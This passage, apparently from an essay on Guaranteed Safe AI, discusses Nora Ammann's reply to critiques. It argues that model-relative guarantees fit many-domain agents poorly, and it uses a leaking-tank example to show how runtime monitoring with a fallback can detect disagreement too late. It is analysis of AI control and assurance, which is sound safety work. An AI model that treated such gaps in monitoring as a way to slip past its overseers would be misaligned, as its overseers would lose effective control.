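Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann mainly argues that the guarantee was always meant to be relative to a model, and that an imperfect model can still support better assurance than testing alone. The model needs to cover only what matters for a particular use, and the specification can rule out specific harms without defining everything people value.

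This reply answers the objection that no model is perfect, since engineers also certify bridges and aircraft with imperfect models. It is less convincing for an agent that can act in many domains, because the successful closed-loop proofs are about machines whose equations people already knew. A many-domain agent would need a model of everything it might affect, including people who respond to its actions.

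Proponents also suggest comparing the model's predictions with observations during use, and switching to a fallback if they disagree. This helps only if the fallback still works by the time the disagreement is noticed. In the leaking tank, the first wrong prediction comes after one minute, when the level is 95 litres instead of the predicted 94 and the flow is 4. Even if the leak stopped at that moment, the tank would overflow.
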